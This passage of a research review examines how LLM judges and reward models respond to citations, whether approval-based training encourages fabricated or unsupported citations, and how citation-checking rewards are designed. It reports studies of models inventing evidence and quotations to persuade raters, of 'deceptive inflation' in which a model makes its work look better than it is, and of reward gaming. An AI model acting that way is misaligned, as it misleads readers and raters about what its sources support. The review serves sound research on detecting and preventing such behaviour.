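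In their first attempt, they sorted the questions into eleven broad subjects, such as web development and cybersecurity, collected real references for each, and added the relevant list to the end of every answer. In the second, they looked at how GPT-4 had answered each question, found five to seven references to match, and spread them through the answer being judged.

The model's score fell by about half in both attempts, by 49% in the first and 48% in the second. Many of the judge's comments described the citations as "unnecessary".

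In another experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Feuer and colleagues changed an important fact in every answer to make it wrong, and the score fell by only 13%. A sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Those answers came from a different model, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the judge seems to have penalized references that looked out of place more than false statements.

Several differences could explain why these references failed even though Ye's citations changed so many verdicts. Ye and colleagues added one citation, written to fit the answer, while Feuer and colleagues added several. Arena-Hard-Auto's questions are mostly technical, and few people expect references after a piece of code. Its instructions also tell the judge to value concise answers, whereas Ye's judges often mentioned depth and detail in their explanations. Poor relevance is unlikely to be the main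 reason, because the references in the second attempt fitted the questions much better but did almost as badly.

The two results may not conflict. GPT-4o changed its verdict more often after Ye and colleagues added a citation, but in some of those cases it could have marked the answer down for the citation.

### Wrong answers with academic references

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations can make a judge choose a false answer over a true one. They had a language model add fabricated studies and academic jargon to the wrong answers to 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One wrong answer cited an invented 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that charging a phone past 100% kills it. The judge had to choose between this and the correct answer, that nothing in particular happens.

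The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer. Guessing would give 50%. The last column comes from a separate test, also based on TruthfulQA, in which the wrong answers had very confident wording but no citations.

| Judge | Citations, standard instructions | Citations, judge reviews its verdict | Citations, judge warned beforehand | Confident wording, standard instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
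| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 84.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 65.6% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

With standard instructions, Gemma did no better than guessing when the wrong answers had citations. However, the citations may not be the only cause, because Yin and colleagues also had the language model rewrite the correct answers in a casual or hesitant style. One rewritten answer correctly denied that the MMR vaccine is linked to autism but ended with "not totally sure though". Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the original answers.

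The test with confident wording serves as a rough control, since its rewriting instructions were different and its questions may have been too. In that test, the correct answers were also rewritten to sound hesitant, yet all three judges chose them more than 92% of the time. Hesitant wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain the poor results with citations.

Some of the answers marked wrong are also debatable. One question asks what link between vaccines and autism Wakefield's paper in the *Lancet* confirmed. The answer marked wrong says Wakefield documented such a link in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. The paper was real, but the link was false and the journal later retracted the paper. A judge could choose this answer because it describes what the paper claimed, rather than because it includes a citation.

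All three judges did better, by between 11.6 and 23.8 points, when they were warned beforehand that fake citations and jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that they shouldn't penalise an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure. Asking a judge to check its verdict for bias afterwards helped less. Claude made 106 mistakes under the standard instructions, of which the warning corrected 62 and the review 28.

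In a typical failed review, Claude recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but decided that its verdict was unbiased because the cited answer was more relevant to the question. Recognising a fake citation therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will act on it. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo were also good at spotting authority bias in Ye's study, each identifying it in 84% of the cases where it was present.

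Yin's test doesn't establish that a warning makes judges careful about citations. The answer with the academic references was always wrong, so a judge that rejected every cited answer would score 100%. The test would also need correct answers with good citations to show whether the warning improves judgement or just makes the judge more likely to reject any cited answer. Training a model with an overcautious judge could produce a model that avoids citing sources.

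### True claims that models got wrong

Distrust of citations may explain the most surprising result in AuthorityBench, a benchmark by Khurana and colleagues. Each prompt presents a claim from general knowledge, science, law or medicine, often with a citation that gives an author, publication and year. The seven models respond to the claim rather than choose between two answers, so the benchmark provides only indirect evidence about judges.

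Another model, Qwen3-8B, then marks each response as a hallucination or not. It is given details of the citation and whether the claim is true. The "hallucination rate" is the share of responses it marks as hallucinations, excluding refusals. "Hallucination" usually means made-up information, but here it also includes wrongly denying a true claim. Two people labelled a sample of 1,500 responses and agreed on 90.7% of them.

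Fabricated citations raised the hallucination rate on true claims in every model. Their effect on false claims varied.

| Model | Increase on true claims, in points | Change on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | Fewer hallucinations |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 19.6 | Fewer hallucinations |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | Fewer hallucinations |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | More hallucinations |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3.8 | More hallucinations |
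| Gemma 3 4B | 3.7 | More hallucinations |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2 | No clear change |

When citations were added to back up the claims, Llama, GPT and Claude made more mistakes on true claims and fewer on false ones. Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to "authority pressure", but a model that deferred to the citations would accept more claims of both kinds, which would reduce errors on true claims and increase them on false ones. The simplest explanation is that the citations made Llama, GPT and Claude reject more claims, whether or not they were true. This can't explain the results for the Gemma models or Phi, which did worse on both kinds of claim.

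There was good reason to doubt the citations, since about half came from a different field than the claim. DeepSeek's hallucination rate on legal claims was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other fields. Hallucination was worst for general knowledge, where Llama and Claude hallucinated on more than 77% of true claims with fabricated citations. Even the "real" citations for these claims were mismatched, because the researchers took them from science, law and medicine. The journal's prestige made little difference, which is also hard to reconcile with deference to authority.

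The scoring could also account for some of the increase. If a model accepts a true claim but describes the fabricated study as real, Qwen3-8B might reasonably mark the response as a hallucination, even though the model got the claim right. Khurana and colleagues don't separate this kind of error from denying the claim.

The paper's tables contradict its statement that true claims with fabricated citations had the highest hallucination rate in all seven models. There were two exceptions. Gemma 3 4B had a rate of 24.1% on these claims and 42.2% on false claims without any citation, while DeepSeek had rates of 16.3% and 19.4%.

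If judges react the same way, an accurate answer could lose because of a strange reference. That would be reasonable if the instructions asked about source quality, but a mistake if they asked only which answer was correct.

### Links in trained reward models

The best evidence on reward models comes from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected 200 answers containing links and made a copy of each with the links removed. They tested how often GPT-4 Turbo and six smaller models trained on preferences favoured the version with links, counting ties as half a win.

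| Model | Type | Favoured the version with links |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 87.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Trained to compare two answers | 84.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained to judge answers in words | 75.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Bradley–Terry reward model | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | Bradley–Terry reward model | 62.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | Trained by direct preference optimization | 58.0% |
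| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model that scores several qualities | 27.0% |

Six of the seven judges favoured links. The exception was ArmoRM, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring separate qualities made it less sensitive to formatting. But ArmoRM favoured links 27% of the time, which is about as far from an even split as Skywork-Critic's 75%, so it seems to have preferred answers without links.

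Removing a link can make an answer worse, such as when someone asks for a useful website, so an even split isn't necessarily the right target. Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether the links worked or supported anything, so the test can't separate a preference for useful links from a preference for any link. The percentages show how often the version with links scored higher but not by how much, which also matters in training.

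This preference doesn't seem to come from human voters. Zhang and colleagues found that people favoured longer answers, lists and bold text, but not links, in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 did favour links as a judge. Answers with links also tended to win in the data used to train Zephyr, which GPT-4 had labelled. A reward model trained on an LLM judge's labels can therefore learn to favour links even if human raters don't.

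Relatively few comparisons may be enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues added roughly 500 pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one to a dataset of about 71,600 pairs. The resulting reward model favoured lists 77.5% of the time, up from 51%. They ran this experiment only on lists and bold text, but links are also rare in preference data, so a few hundred biased comparisons could plausibly have a similar effect.

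A judge that prefers answers with links doesn't necessarily prefer answers with more links. When the diversity of sources stayed the same, a larger version of Skywork-Critic penalised extra citations more than any of Hou's other judges did. By contrast, a preference model that Naboulsi trained only on surface features of citations rewarded higher numbers of citations. Developers would have to test the particular reward model they plan to use, varying the number of links as well as whether an answer has any.

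### Giving the judge the source text

A judge without the source text can assess a citation only by its appearance and the model's prior knowledge. It seems most likely to share the human weakness when a citation is specific and fits the answer, as in Yin's test, and less likely when the references look like padding or come from the wrong field. But penalizing padding doesn't establish whether the sources support the claims. GPT-4o-mini marked down answers with real references, and it would probably have missed an unsupported claim with one neat citation.

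Judging is easier when the judge is given the cited passage, because it only has to decide whether that text supports the claim. Models can often do this well, as Grok did in Xu's audit of Google's AI Overviews. HallOumi, the classifier in Agnoli's medical audit, made more mistakes.

Even a judge with HallOumi's accuracy would do much better than one that goes by appearance. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one's link supports its claim and the other's doesn't. The judge picks the answer it labels as supported, and guesses if it gives both the same label. With HallOumi's accuracy (76.1% on supported statements and 90.9% on unsupported ones), and assuming its errors on the two answers are independent, it would pick the better answer (76.1 + 90.9)/2 = 83.5% of the time. A judge that couldn't read the linked pages and found both links equally plausible would be right half the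 time.

The judge also has to be able to retrieve the cited page. Naboulsi used a judge that searched the web to check whether cited works existed, and when its searches became less reliable, it wrongly labelled real works as fabricated. A judge used in training should therefore be able to report that it couldn't find or read a source, instead of having to call the citation good or bad.

A judge that has the source text may not use it, particularly if it also has to weigh style, completeness and tone. None of these studies compared the same judge with and without the source text. A simple experiment would be to show a judge the same pairs of answers with no pages, with the cited pages, and with unrelated pages under the original titles. If its verdicts were the same with the cited pages as with the unrelated ones, it would still be judging the citations by their appearance.

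## Whether training on approval produces unsupported citations

A model that has no source for a claim can leave the claim uncited or add a citation that doesn't support it. Suppose the bad citation gains b units of reward when the rater doesn't check it, compared with no citation, and loses c units when the rater does. If the chance of a check is p, adding the citation pays on average when

(1 − p) × b > p × c

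To remove the incentive, the penalty must be at least (1 − p)/p times the gain.

| Chance of a check | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | Equal to the gain |
| 26% | 2.8 times the gain |
| 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 1% | 99 times the gain |

When an answer had sources, Kim's participants opened at least one 26% of the time, which is an upper limit on how often they checked. Pew found a 1% click rate for the sources in Google's AI Overviews.

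Even rare checks give some reward for good sourcing. A supported citation earns b whether or not anyone checks it, so on average it earns p × (b + c) more than an unsupported one, where p is the chance of a check and c is the penalty for failing it. If p is 10% and c equals b, the advantage is a fifth of b. A model that can easily find a good source should therefore learn to use it. The incentive to cite badly matters when a good source doesn't exist or is hard to find.

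### How much a vote can punish

Votes between two answers can't easily impose a ninefold penalty, because a rater can only penalize a bad citation by choosing the other answer. In the invented example from earlier, raters who don't check pick the answer with unsupported links 73% of the time, 23 points above an even split. If every rater who checked voted against that answer, the loss would be 50 points, or about 2.2 times the gain. A reward model learns from the average vote, so at least 31.5% of raters would have to check and reject the answer for the incentive to disappear.

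This calculation assumes that raters check all answers equally often. In practice they probably check more when something looks suspicious, so the losses are concentrated in a few comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but part of its proof applies to any behaviour. It shows that a small amount of training makes a behaviour more common if its average learned reward is higher than that of the alternative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, so a few comparisons that an answer almost always loses can outweigh many that it wins slightly more often than not.

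A 73% win rate corresponds to a score of about +1. If raters check in one comparison out of ten, the bad citation has to score −9 in those comparisons to cancel its gains in the others. This is the same ninefold penalty as before, and at that score raters would choose the bad citation in only about one checked comparison in 8,000. If they check in one comparison out of five, a score of −4 is enough, and they would choose it in about one checked comparison in 56. Concentrated checking is therefore more effective than the same amount of checking spread evenly, but it still has to be fairly common.

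If raters check only the citations that look suspicious, the reward model can also learn to penalise that look, and training will then favour bad citations that look normal. Shapira and colleagues show that as training pressure increases, whether training reinforces a behaviour depends more on its highest-scoring examples and less on its average score. A few very convincing fake citations could then outweigh many unconvincing ones.

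Researchers tested the theory on sycophancy. For each prompt containing a false belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the belief, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest, as the theory predicts. Nobody seems to have run the same test with supported and unsupported citations, though it would take few resources.

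*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who see only part of what a system did and have to guess the rest. One of its examples is ChatGPT's users, who rate answers without seeing the web pages it read. In this model, training on such ratings favours whatever looks best to the rater. The paper proves that if the resulting system is worse than the best possible one, it must show at least one of two faults. The first is "deceptive inflation", which means making its work look better than it is, for example by adding an irrelevant link. The second is "overjustification", which means working just to make a good impression, for example by searching for five sources for a well-known fact.

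Lang and colleagues also found that the problem disappears if raters know exactly how the system behaves and reason perfectly about it. Such raters would ignore links from a system that adds them to every claim. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but the finding supports telling raters how often a system cites sources for false claims.

Researchers haven't measured b, c and p separately for citations in preference votes, but they may not need to, because the votes already combine the three. On Search Arena, answers with more irrelevant citations tended to get more votes. If the citations caused those extra votes, adding them raised approval there, even after whatever checking the voters did. On SciArena, answers with more irrelevant or contradicting citations tended to lose, so adding them probably didn't raise approval.

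### Fabricated citations before and after post-training

An incentive doesn't guarantee that training will produce the behaviour. Naboulsi looked for it in twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training), four from each of three open-weight models: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The first checkpoint of each was the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The other three came from successive stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written answers; direct preference optimization; and a final stage, which for the Tülu models was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

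The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. Each domain had 100 questions at each of three levels of difficulty: well-known works, real but obscure works that had been cited 2 to 49 times, and works that don't exist. Each checkpoint answered every question under four different prompts, which produced 43,200 answers and 40,840 citations. An answer counted as fabricated if it included at least one made-up citation, and an answer with no citations counted as honest.

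Naboulsi estimates, using a statistical model, that the fabrication rate for questions about obscure works was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after all of it. The abstract presents these as overall rates, but the raw rates across all the questions and prompts were about 7% and 47%.

The raw data also show when the rise happened. The figures below are averages across the three families, calculated from the rates for each checkpoint. The last column is the second divided by the first.

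| Stage | Answers with a citation | Answers with a fabricated citation | Fabricated, among answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.1% | 7.2% | 48% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.0% | 32.7% | 54% |
| Direct preference optimization | 80.0% | 47.1% | 59% |
| Final stage | 80.3% | 47.5% | 59% |

Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, before the models had learned from any preferences. Preference training added another 12 to 16 points in each family, and the final stage added almost nothing.

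The last column suggests that post-training mainly made the models cite more often. When base models cited something, about half of their answers already contained a fabrication. This share changed much only in the smaller Tülu family, where it rose from about 44% to 65%. It changed by less than two points in the other two families.

Preference training may not have made individual citations more likely to be fake. Answers with citations averaged 1.4 of them after supervised fine-tuning and 1.7 after preference training. If each citation has the same chance of being fake, the extra ones alone would raise the share of answers with a fabrication from 54% to about 61%, slightly more than the actual increase. Readers still get more fake references, but the result is more consistent with a reward for adding citations than with a reward for inventing sources. Naboulsi didn't examine whether the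 preference data favoured citations.

### Asking for citations

The study's strongest result comes from giving the same models a question with and without a request for at least two academic citations. The request raised the estimated fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained checkpoints, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. These changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, and the gap was similar in all three domains.

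When asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing anything, probably because a base model continues a text and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Their drop therefore doesn't show that they were careful. It also didn't hold up when Naboulsi added three more checkpoints. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B went from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, much like a post-trained model, and he doesn't know why. With all fifteen checkpoints, the gap was 41.5 points, and the increase in the post-trained models was almost unchanged.

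A request for citations could also increase fabrication just by making answers longer. This was tested with a third prompt, which required at least three detailed paragraphs and did not mention sources. The post-trained checkpoints fabricated citations in 45.5% of these answers, compared with 73.8% when asked for citations. Length therefore accounts for some of the increase over the bare question, but asking for citations adds about 28 percentage points.

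The fourth prompt told the models to say so if they weren't certain a source existed, because uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Compared with the bare question, this cut the fabrication rate across all checkpoints from 29.4% to 8.2% for obscure works and from 55.0% to 13.9% for non-existent works.

### The prediction that failed

Before collecting any data, Naboulsi registered a prediction that during post-training, fabrication would rise most steeply on the questions about obscure works. Unlike the works in the questions about non-existent works, these can be cited, but a model is unlikely to remember them well enough to do so easily. He reasoned that a model should behave similarly on both kinds of question if it fabricates only because it lacks the reference, but differently if training has taught it to fabricate.

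The rise was about as steep for obscure works as for famous ones. With twelve checkpoints, each stage of training raised the odds of fabrication 1.09 times as much for obscure works, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21, but the test had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect he had predicted. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance was 83%, and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to his prediction.

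This counts against the idea that models learned to fabricate specifically when they had no real source. It's weaker evidence against the broader idea that the incentive leads to fabrication, because a model rewarded for citing more may add references to every answer. Questions about famous works can also be hard to answer without fabricating. When the prompt required two citations, 44.9% of answers to these questions contained a fabrication, perhaps because a model that could cite the famous work still needed a second reference.

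Naboulsi then tested whether a crude reward would favour the post-trained models. He trained a preference model on 14,400 Tülu answers, half of them from post-trained checkpoints. Its only inputs were the number of citations, whether their format was right, and whether the author names and venues looked plausible. When it compared OLMo's base model with its final version, it chose the final version's answer 86% of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, this fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference model was therefore rewarding the number of citations, and there's no sign that convincing details raised its scores. The result shows that a crude reward could favour post-trained models, but not that developers used one.

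### What the study could measure

The study used two steps to decide which citations were fake. A program looked each one up in bibliographic databases, and a language model with web search re-examined those the program couldn't confirm. The original plan was to trust the program when it found a match. In a hand check, 8 out of 20 such matches turned out to be fabrications, so Naboulsi had the language model re-examine another 6,852 matches. The figures above include that correction. Without it, the 47.8-point gap shrinks to 33.5 points, and the 28-point effect of asking for citations instead of length shrinks to 12.6 points.

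The judge's behaviour also changed partway through the project. The share of citations it assessed without searching or checking in any other way rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and it labelled more citations as fabricated. It later went back to searching, but the rate of fabricated labels stayed higher. Tests showed no clear sign that the change affected some training stages more than others, so it probably distorts the absolute rates more than the comparisons between stages. When the judge called a citation fabricated, it was right about 78% of the time, and it caught 78% of the fabrications identified by hand. Naboulsi did all the hand labelling himself, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

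The study offers no evidence about the main problem in generative search engines, which is that they cite real pages that don't support the sentence beside them. The fifteen models it tested had no search tool, and none was a closed commercial model. The judge was told to decide whether a work existed, not whether it supported the claim.

### Invented evidence after training on human feedback

An earlier experiment compared the same model before and after training on human approval, though its answers used quotations and arguments instead of references. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama 2 model answer questions about long stories by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. They trained one version with a general reward model, which was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with a task-specific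 reward model, which was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments.

They then had 35 experienced readers judge answers to 250 questions, giving them the story on screen but only three minutes per question. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the readers could check a few quotations at best. The last column covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

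| Reward model | Rise in approval | Readers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that readers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate after training. It had invented evidence before training too, but some of that was nonsensical or irrelevant, and readers found the later inventions more convincing. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The reader agreed and gave the statistics as a reason. The model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder to catch because they match the story.

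Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded. The model being trained was given such a short extract that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score mainly by being persuasive.

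Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again left out part of the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the original paper's tests with human readers, the task-specific reward model or a separate programming task. They still think that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal training.

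The criticism makes the experiment weaker evidence about training in general but more relevant to citations. Reward models commonly score citations without the cited pages, just as the one in the experiment scored arguments about a story it hadn't seen. The repeat suggests that the same kind of reward can produce much better answers when both models have the source text. Neither team counted how much of the evidence was invented, so the effect on quotations is unclear.

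Wen and colleagues also trained a version on whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy improved, and readers accepted its wrong answers much less often than those of the versions trained on approval. This comparison is useful because it changes the reward and keeps most other things the same. But the new reward ignored the argument, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a model were rewarded for citing sources and penalised for misusing them.

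### Other explanations for fabricated citations

A model might fabricate references because it hasn't learned any real ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions, and mentioned made-up article titles as an example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument by showing that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. Some facts follow no pattern that would let a model make this distinction. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. They estimated that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

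The details of an obscure paper are similar, because nobody can work out its authors and page numbers from its subject. Missing information therefore explains why base models fabricate so often when they do cite. It doesn't explain why the same checkpoint fabricates twice as often after a request for citations, since the request doesn't change the information stored in the model. That information affects whether a reference is real, but something else must affect how often the model gives one.

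The increase in fabricated citations could come from the prompt's demand for two references. Post-trained models follow instructions, so they may supply two references even when they have no suitable ones. Naboulsi accepts that this could account for his main result. It is also consistent with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches models to follow instructions, having produced most of the increase. It explains less well why models fabricated references 34.2% of the time when the prompt didn't request sources, although those questions were about particular works, which encourages a model to give a reference.

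A third explanation is how benchmarks are scored. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Training models to do well on such tests will encourage guessing, and models could come to guess at references too.

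Benchmarks create a different incentive from unchecked approval. On a benchmark, the grader checks every answer, but a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. Human raters might penalize a mistake, but few look for one. More checking should therefore reduce fabrication if approval is the cause, but it wouldn't help on a benchmark unless wrong answers also scored lower than blanks. A benchmark also rewards knowledge by scoring a real reference above a fake one, whereas a rater who never checks gives both the same score.

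Fabrication dropped sharply when the models were given permission to be uncertain. This fits the benchmark explanation, because it suggests that the models could hold back but usually didn't. It fits the instruction-following explanation equally well, since the models were again following the prompt. Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has reduced some kinds of false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so it doesn't always make models less truthful.

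Another of Naboulsi's experiments suggests that missing knowledge only partly explains fabricated citations. He trained a simple classifier to tell real citations from fabricated ones using the smaller Tülu model's internal activity as it processed them. Given one of each from questions it hadn't seen, the classifier would pick out the fake about 89% of the time. A similar classifier trained on true and false general statements did no better than guessing. The model's internal activity therefore contains information that training could use to discourage fabrication, though this doesn't show that the model knows a reference is fake.

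These explanations can all be true at once. A model may learn to cite from written examples, cite more because raters like citations, and invent details because it lacks the real ones. Developers need to know how much fabrication would remain if raters stopped approving of unsupported citations.

### Varying the reward during training

To test whether training on approval produces unsupported citations, researchers would have to change only the reward. They could take one checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning and train several copies of it with the same prompts, method, number of steps and reward model, which would be trained on ordinary votes. A program would check a random sample of each copy's citations against their sources and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each one that failed. The share of citations checked would differ from copy to copy.

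The researchers would first need to measure b by scoring the same answers with and without unsupported citations. If the program caught a bad citation, the reward model would still add b, so a penalty of four times b would leave a net loss of three times b. By the inequality, bad citations should lower the average reward once the program checks more than 25% of them. Copies with checks on 0% or 10% of citations should therefore learn to add more unsupported ones, and a copy with checks on 50% should learn to add fewer. If all the copies ended up with similar rates of unsupported citations, approval would probably not be an important cause.

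The same experiment could test the other explanations. Half the test prompts could ask for citations. If models fabricate citations only because they follow instructions, all the copies should do so about equally often when asked. To test the effect of scoring, some copies could receive the same reward for admitting they have no source as for a supported citation. Giving some copies a search tool would show how much of the problem comes from lack of knowledge, and would extend the experiment to citations of real pages that don't support the claim.

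The main outcome should be the share of citations that lack support, reported alongside the number of citations per answer. With a raw count of unsupported citations, a copy that cites more would look worse even if each citation were just as reliable, as may have happened after preference training in Naboulsi's data. Detecting a change from 59% to 54% would take about 1,500 citations from each copy, if the citations were independent. That isn't many, but two training runs with identical rewards can produce different behavior, so the researchers would need several copies for each checking rate. The cost should be manageable with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the Tülu and OLMo checkpoints are already public.

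## Reward designs that check the support

Several teams have trained models on rewards based on the cited evidence. Some rewards depend only on which source the model picks, while others depend on whether the source supports the claim or whether the model used it. A model can earn any of these rewards without good evidence.

The weakest check is whether the model cites the right source. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to restore missing citations in computer science papers. The model saw a passage with one citation removed, searched an index of papers, and picked one of the results. It earned a reward of 1 if that was the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise. Training raised its accuracy on 299 new passages from 49.4% to 59.8%.

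The model can't invent a paper, because it can only pick from the index. But the reward treats the author's citation as correct, so the model earns 1 for picking the paper the author cited, even if that paper doesn't support the passage, and 0 for picking a better one. Choi and colleagues leave the question of whether the paper supports the passage to a separate check.

### Quotations judged by people

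Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked people to judge directly whether the evidence supported the answer. Their system, GopherCite, uses a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher that answers a question and gives a quotation as evidence. The system sends the question to Google and gives the model text from the results. While the model writes the quotation, a program lets it use only wording from that text, so the quotation is always genuine.

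Raters compared two answers, each with its quotation. They marked an answer "plausible" if it would be a reasonable reply in conversation, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They had to mark an answer unsupported if they needed more information or knew it was false. They then chose the answer they preferred. The team trained a reward model on 33,242 such pairs to predict the preference and whether each answer was plausible and supported. The model's input, like the raters', included the quotation but not the rest of the document.

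The table shows how often raters found answers both plausible and supported. The test sets have only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points.

| | Short factual questions | Questions that need an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best-scoring of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
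| After reinforcement learning, best-scoring of several answers | 74.8% | 66.9% |

When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, its success rate on the others rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations.

As a baseline, Menick and colleagues paired correct answers to the factual questions with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article. Raters accepted only 3.5% of these, compared with 83.5% when the same answers came with a passage chosen by an annotator. People are evidently good at rejecting irrelevant evidence when they see a short quotation and have to say whether it supports the answer.

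Raters also favored better evidence. In another baseline, a program picked the sentence whose words best matched the question and answer. Raters preferred this version to the same answer with the annotator's passage only 34.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.64 in the reward model's scores. Length may explain some of the gap, because the annotators' passages were typically whole paragraphs.

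A model can still do well on this reward by quoting out of context, as in the earlier example of the supplement and colds. Menick and colleagues found that their models could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and their system did not try to filter out unreliable ones. They warn in their abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". The system also did not improve in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, partly because a document can support a claim about a fictional world.

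### Support scored by a program

Human ratings are slow to collect, so later teams automated the check. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's scoring method into a reward. They first taught LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, to imitate cited answers from ChatGPT, and then scored its own answers in three ways:

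- Each sentence earns +0.2 if the passages cited for it imply it, and −0.2 if they don't.
- Each citation earns +0.2 if it helps to support its sentence, and −0.2 if it doesn't.
- Each key fact in a reference answer earns +0.2 if the model's answer includes it, and −0.2 if it doesn't.

In reinforcement learning, the program gives each reward at the relevant point in the text, such as the end of a sentence or citation marker. This worked better than giving the total reward at the end, probably because it shows the model which part of the answer each reward was for. Citation recall and precision rose, and correctness stayed level or improved. The best version beat ChatGPT by an average of 4.0%, 0.9% and 10.6% on three sets of questions.

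These gains are hard to interpret because the team used the same automatic measures for training and testing. If the entailment model wrongly accepts certain sentences, training makes them more common and the test counts them as an improvement. The rewards are also summed across the answer, so an extra sentence with one good citation adds 0.4, as much as the model gains by including a key fact it would otherwise have missed. A model could therefore pad its answers with sentences that are easy to support, although part of the training limited the number of sentences.

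The scheme penalizes an unsupportive citation more than a missing one. A sentence without a citation scores −0.2, while a sentence with one unsupportive citation scores −0.4.

### The citation reward in DR Tulu

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to long reports with DR Tulu, an open deep research agent that they built on Qwen3-8B and first released in November 2025. When the agent cites a source, it marks the words of the claim and gives the identifier of a snippet from its search results.

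The citation reward has two parts. The first is the share of valid identifiers:

V = distinct cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet / all distinct cited identifiers

V is 0 if the answer has no citations. For the second part, a program splits the answer into claims, and a language model judges each one. If a claim has citations, the judge reads all its cited snippets together and gives two scores:

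- Recall, r, is 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't.
- Precision, p, is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't.

If a claim has no citation, p is 1. The judge then decides whether the claim needs a citation, and r is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The score for each claim is the harmonic mean of the two:

f = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0

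The total is

citation reward = 0.6 × (average of f) + 0.4 × V

A fully supported claim has an f of 1, and a partly supported claim with relevant snippets has an f of 0.67. An uncited claim scores 1 if the judge classifies it as needing no citation and 0 otherwise.

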